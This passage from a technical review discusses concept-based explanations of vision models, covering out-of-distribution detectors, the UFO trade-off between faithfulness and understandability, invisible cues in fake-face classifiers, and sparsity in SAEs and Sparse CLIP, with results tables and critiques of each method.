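Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*. An out-of-distribution detector decides whether a picture resembles a classifier's training data. If the picture doesn't, the classifier can decline to answer instead of, for example, labelling a photo of a beach as a dolphin. Choi and colleagues explained five detectors, each attached to an Inception-V3 classifier for 50 kinds of animal.

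Their method starts from the objective of Yeh and colleagues, written $O$ here, which looks for concepts from which the network can still recover the right class. It adds three terms:

$$\max_{C,\,g}\; O - \lambda_{\text{mse}}J_{\text{mse}} - \lambda_{\text{norm}}J_{\text{norm}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}}J_{\text{sep}}$$

$C$ contains the concept directions, and $g$ is a small network that turns concept scores back into activations. $J_{\text{norm}}$ is the squared error in those activations, $J_{\text{mse}}$ is the squared error in the detector's score, and $J_{\text{sep}}$ rewards separability. Each $\lambda$ is the weight of its term.

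"Separability" has an unusual meaning here. It is the difference between the pictures that the detector accepts and those it rejects, not the difference between concepts. For one predicted class, it is

$$J_{\text{sep}} = (\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^{\top} S_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the average concept scores of accepted and rejected pictures, and $S_w$ measures the spread within the two groups. With a single concept, averages of 5 and 2 and a spread of 3 give 9/3, or 3. Two nearly identical "fur" concepts could each separate the groups well, although they would fail the usual separability requirement.

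Choi and colleagues raised $\lambda_{\text{sep}}$ for a detector called Energy, with the other two weights at zero. At large weights, two other measures fell. The first was detection completeness, the share of the detector's better-than-chance performance that remains when it works from the concepts alone. The second was coherency, which they measured as

$$\frac{1}{mK}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{x' \in T_i} \phi(x')\cdot c_i$$

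Here $c_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $T_i$ is the set of the $K$ image patches closest to $c_i$, and $\phi(x')$ gives the activations of patch $x'$. With $\lambda_{\text{sep}}$ at 75, coherency was 0.768. Choi and colleagues display only patches that score above 0.8 for a concept, which would leave few examples to show. They conclude that users could hardly understand such concepts, but they did not test this with people.

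The loss of completeness looks avoidable. The table shows results on photos of places as Choi and colleagues raised $\lambda_{\text{sep}}$ from 0 to 50 while keeping both accuracy terms on. The separability values are improvements over a baseline.

| Detector | Detection completeness, weight 0 | Weight 50 | Separability, weight 0 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.947 | 0.960 | 1.892 | 2.756 |
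| ODIN | 0.951 | 0.973 | 1.166 | 1.813 |
| Generalized-ODIN | 0.951 | 0.971 | 1.461 | 1.835 |
| Energy | 0.965 | 0.943 | 1.266 | 1.839 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.950 | 0.961 | 1.532 | 2.616 |

Both measures improved for four of the five detectors, and the same four improved on two other test collections. The exception was Energy, the detector that Choi and colleagues had used to demonstrate the conflict. Completeness for the classifier's own predictions fell slightly for all five, by 0.002 to 0.013.

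The fall in coherency may come partly from the formula used to measure it. Suppose fur patches have activations (0.8, 0.6) and grass patches have (0, 1). A concept direction pointing at fur gives fur a score of 1 and grass 0.6, a gap of 0.4. Turning the direction to (1, 0) changes the scores to 0.8 and 0, which doubles the gap. Coherency drops from 1 to 0.8, but the concept's closest patches are still the same fur patches and look just as alike. The formula compares each patch with the direction, not with the other patches, so coherency can fall even when the patches are as consistent as before.

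A more practical drawback is a longer list of concepts. With a separability weight of 10 and the accuracy terms switched on, Choi and colleagues had 100 distinct concepts left after removing duplicates, compared with 44 for the original objective. These concepts were more specific, such as "furry dog skin" instead of something vaguely doglike, but 100 is far more than most people will accept in an explanation.

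Later work by Erogullari and colleagues on separability in the usual sense fits the same pattern. Pushing CAVs moderately towards being perpendicular helps, but pushing them too hard does harm.

### Understandability and faithfulness

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, built a method with separate controls for understandability and faithfulness. It explains a classifier through named concepts in two linear steps. The first computes a value for each concept from the activations, and the second computes class scores from those values. Training minimises

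$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{mimic}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$$

where $L_{\text{mimic}}$ is the error in copying the classifier and $L_{\text{align}}$ is the error in matching people's labels for the concepts.

The faithfulness control sets whether the explanation has to copy all the class scores or only the predicted class. The understandability control sets the form of the concept values. For the concept "bed", the most understandable setting uses a person's label of present or absent, the middle setting uses a probability such as 0.74, and the least understandable setting allows any number. "Understandability" therefore refers to the format of the explanation, and Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test it with people.

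The experiments used labelled photos and 309 candidate concepts to explain a ResNet18 that recognises scenes. The table shows the average distance between the explanation's class scores and the classifier's when the explanation had to copy the scores for all classes. A lower distance means the explanation is more faithful.

| Concept values | Indoor or outdoor | 16 groups of scenes |
|---|---|---|
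| Present or absent | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 2.54 |
| Any number | 0.93 | 1.26 |

For 20 individual types of scene, the distance was 4.12 with present-or-absent labels and 2.20 with unrestricted numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as they become more understandable. Unrestricted numbers did best each time, but faithfulness didn't decline steadily, since probabilities did worse than present-or-absent labels on the indoor–outdoor task.

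The design of the settings could also have produced this result. People supply the present-or-absent values without using the classifier's activations, so explanations built on them can't reflect a bed that the classifier overlooked. Unrestricted numbers come from the activations and, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, may carry information about things other than the named concept. If "bed" has a value of 3.1 partly because of the wallpaper, the explanation copies the classifier more closely but describes it less accurately. Tapli and colleagues later showed how serious this can be, with models that classified well using "concepts" that were random strings of letters. A small distance therefore shows that an explanation copies the classifier well, which is only part of faithfulness.

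The named concepts also changed with the settings. These are the three with the largest weights for "bedroom":

| Concept values | Copying all class scores | Copying only the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | bed, building, pillow | cap, buffet, saucepan |
| Probabilities | bulletin board, counter, footbridge | counter, food, refrigerator |
| Any number | wardrobe, pitcher, flag | clock, lamp, wardrobe |

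A concept can be on the list because it counts against a class, as "building" does here, so the odd entries may be less strange than they look. Still, two settings typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts for a scene. Two random sets of ten from 309 concepts would share about 0.3 on average.

Some of the disagreement arises because the explanations drew on different candidate concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts before training, separately for each type of concept value. "Bed" is among the top three concepts for several scenes when values are present or absent, but it appears in none of the explanations they list for the other two types, perhaps because it had been removed. This can't explain the differences within a row of the table, where the candidates were the same. In one row, the explanation for the same classifier changed from "bed, building,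 pillow" to "cap, buffet, saucepan" only because it had to reproduce less of the classifier's output. Many combinations of concepts can reproduce a predicted class, so an explanation that only reproduces the class may tell a user little about which concepts the classifier relies on.

### Cues that people cannot see

A classifier may depend on something that people can't see. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) studied classifiers that distinguish real photos of faces from computer-generated ones. The two differ in their high spatial frequencies, which are very fine changes in brightness from one pixel to the next that people can barely see. The study used heat maps instead of concepts, but it shows how necessity and understandability can conflict.

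Wang and colleagues tested whether their classifier needed the fine detail by smoothing it away with an edge-preserving filter. Accuracy fell from 99.97% to 50.00%, the same as guessing. The classifier clearly relied on fine detail, but it may have learned other cues too. The filtered pictures were unlike any it had trained on, and a classifier that put them all in one class would also score 50% if the classes were equally common.

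Removing regions would not have revealed this cue. When Wang and colleagues deleted the 20% of pixels that the heat map marked as most important, accuracy stayed around 99%. Deleting the same number of random pixels reduced accuracy to chance. The cue covers the whole picture, so deleting scattered pixels disturbs it everywhere, while deleting a few large regions leaves most of it intact.

### Dropping the cue or reporting it

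Wang and colleagues propose retraining the model so that it has to use cues people can see. They first tried this on 20,000 real photos, half of which they marked with both faint horizontal stripes and a small white square. A classifier trained on these photos was 100% accurate, and its heat maps mostly covered the striped area and left out the square. A new classifier trained on filtered photos was 99.8% accurate, and its heat maps shifted to the square.

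For generated faces, training the classifier on filtered pictures lowered its accuracy from 99.97% to 98.57%, raising errors from 3 to 143 per 10,000 pictures. But its heat maps now highlighted details such as mismatched earrings and odd teeth. When 84 participants compared heat maps from the two classifiers, 71% of their votes went to the new classifier's.

Participants voted for the heat map that came closer to their own idea of why the face was fake, so the votes measure agreement with human expectations, not how accurately the heat maps explain the classifier. Most participants (73.2%) also felt they had become better at recognising fakes, but the study didn't test this.

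Besides lowering accuracy, retraining produces a different model, whose explanations don't apply to the original, so it doesn't help someone who has to audit a classifier already in use. Wang and colleagues point out that it also works only if the pictures contain a visible cue that the model can use instead. If generated faces had no visible flaws, a classifier limited to visible cues could only guess. The conflict is therefore unavoidable for some tasks but not for others.

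The alternative is to keep the model and report how much of its behaviour the named concepts fail to explain. ELUDE, an earlier method that Ramaswamy and colleagues describe, divides a prediction into a part that labelled concepts can explain and a part that they can't. MCD's leftover subspace serves a similar purpose. This approach describes the original model and discloses the gap, but a user who learns that no named concept explains 40% of a decision can't tell whether that part reflects a valid cue or a quirk of the camera.

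Researchers can sometimes explain an invisible cue with a graph. Wang and colleagues plotted the strength of each spatial frequency in real and generated faces, and the two groups of curves separated clearly at high frequencies. A specialist can understand the graph even though nobody can see the difference in the faces. In this case, necessity conflicts more with the habit of presenting concepts as example patches than with understandability itself.

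### Sparsity penalties for vision SAEs

The usual worry about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that making their concepts more consistent worsens reconstruction or accuracy, as happened with Spatial-SAE. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the size of this loss depends heavily on how researchers make the SAE sparser.

Jacquier and colleagues tested two penalties on TopK SAEs. Both apply to the activations before the SAE selects which items to keep. The first pushes the activations of unselected items towards zero, so that an item is either strongly active or nearly inactive. The second penalises the sum of the activations divided by the length of the activation vector. This ratio is 1 if one item has all the activity and 2 if four items share it equally, so the penalty favours concentrating activity in fewer items.

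The table shows how the first penalty affects SAEs for a supervised vision transformer, tested on ImageNet. Consistency is the average Monosemanticity Score, and reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE accounts for.

| Active items per picture | Consistency, no penalty | With penalty | Reconstruction, no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 77.6% | 78.0% |
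| 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 83.9% | 83.9% |

Without the penalty, allowing more items improves reconstruction and lowers consistency, which is the familiar trade-off. With the penalty, consistency improves at every item limit and reconstruction is no worse. The gains are smaller for the other two models, CLIP and SigLIP2. For SigLIP2 with 32 items, the score rises only from 0.586 to 0.594.

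Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to give the highest consistency without worse reconstruction on validation data. Reconstruction therefore didn't suffer partly because of how they chose the settings, and a stronger penalty could still worsen it. But their results show that the ordinary SAEs could be made more consistent without worse reconstruction. The type of penalty also mattered, since penalising the selected items along with the rest worsened reconstruction much faster and gave a lower peak in consistency.

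The penalties also preserved the class information in the items. For CLIP with 64 items, a simple classifier trained on the SAE's items reached about 82% accuracy with or without either penalty, and with the second penalty it needed fewer items per picture. This doesn't show that the original model uses any of these items.

Jacquier and colleagues judged the similarity of pictures with the same network whose activations the SAE was trained to reconstruct, which is a weakness of the consistency scores. Class purity also rose in nearly all cases, so the gains aren't just a product of that choice. It is less certain that people would understand the items better. As Chiaburu and colleagues argue, a large dictionary, sparse activity and nearly perpendicular directions don't guarantee concepts that make sense to people.

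Simply allowing fewer active items can cost much more. Filus and Pokuciński trained simple classifiers to recognise 100 classes from the items of TopK SAEs. These are their accuracies with the largest dictionaries:

| Network | Original activations | 64 items | 32 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.08% | 91.77% | 91.54% | 90.05% |
| BLIP2 | 96.49% | 94.82% | 94.55% | 90.75% |
| CLIP | 89.83% | 86.84% | 84.55% | 72.06% |

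Going from 64 items to 10 led to a loss of less than 2 points for DINOv3 but almost 15 for CLIP. Reconstruction also fell less for DINOv3, from 76% to 72%, than for CLIP, from 90% to 70%. The loss from greater sparsity therefore depends on the vision model, even with the same type of SAE.

Sparser SAEs have a higher TMS partly because TMS compares the sets of items that pictures activate, and one shared item raises the score more when the sets are small. Two pictures that share one active item have a similarity of 1/19, or 0.053, if each has 10 active items, and 1/127, or 0.008, if each has 64. A similarity of 0.053 is substantial, given that one of the paper's SAEs averages only 0.084. Deleting a single item also does more damage in sparser SAEs, partly because each of 10 items has to carry more of the information than each of 64.

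### Building sparsity into the model

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) made the model itself sparse instead of adding an SAE afterwards. They trained CLIP with a final output 72 times longer than the original, with 55,296 entries, and with negative values in that output set to zero. In the less sparse of their two main models, about 365 entries were active for a typical picture.

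This model averaged 75.6% on six classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model. It did slightly worse on ImageNet itself (77.1% against 78.0%) and on finding the right picture for a caption (43.7% against 45.5%). An even sparser version averaged 75.1% on the classification tests but fell to 41.8% on the caption test. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparsity makes the model concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. If so, a model could lose concepts for secondary objects without its average classification accuracy falling.

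Consistency was measured with Clarity, the average similarity between pictures that activate the same entry, computed with the original CLIP. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559 and two existing SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, against a baseline of 0.485 for the picture collection. At least one of those SAEs came from a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of building sparsity in during training.

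The results do show that a model can become much sparser without losing average classification accuracy. But Sparse CLIP, like the face classifier trained on filtered pictures, is a new model, so its concepts can't explain the predictions of the CLIP models that people already use.
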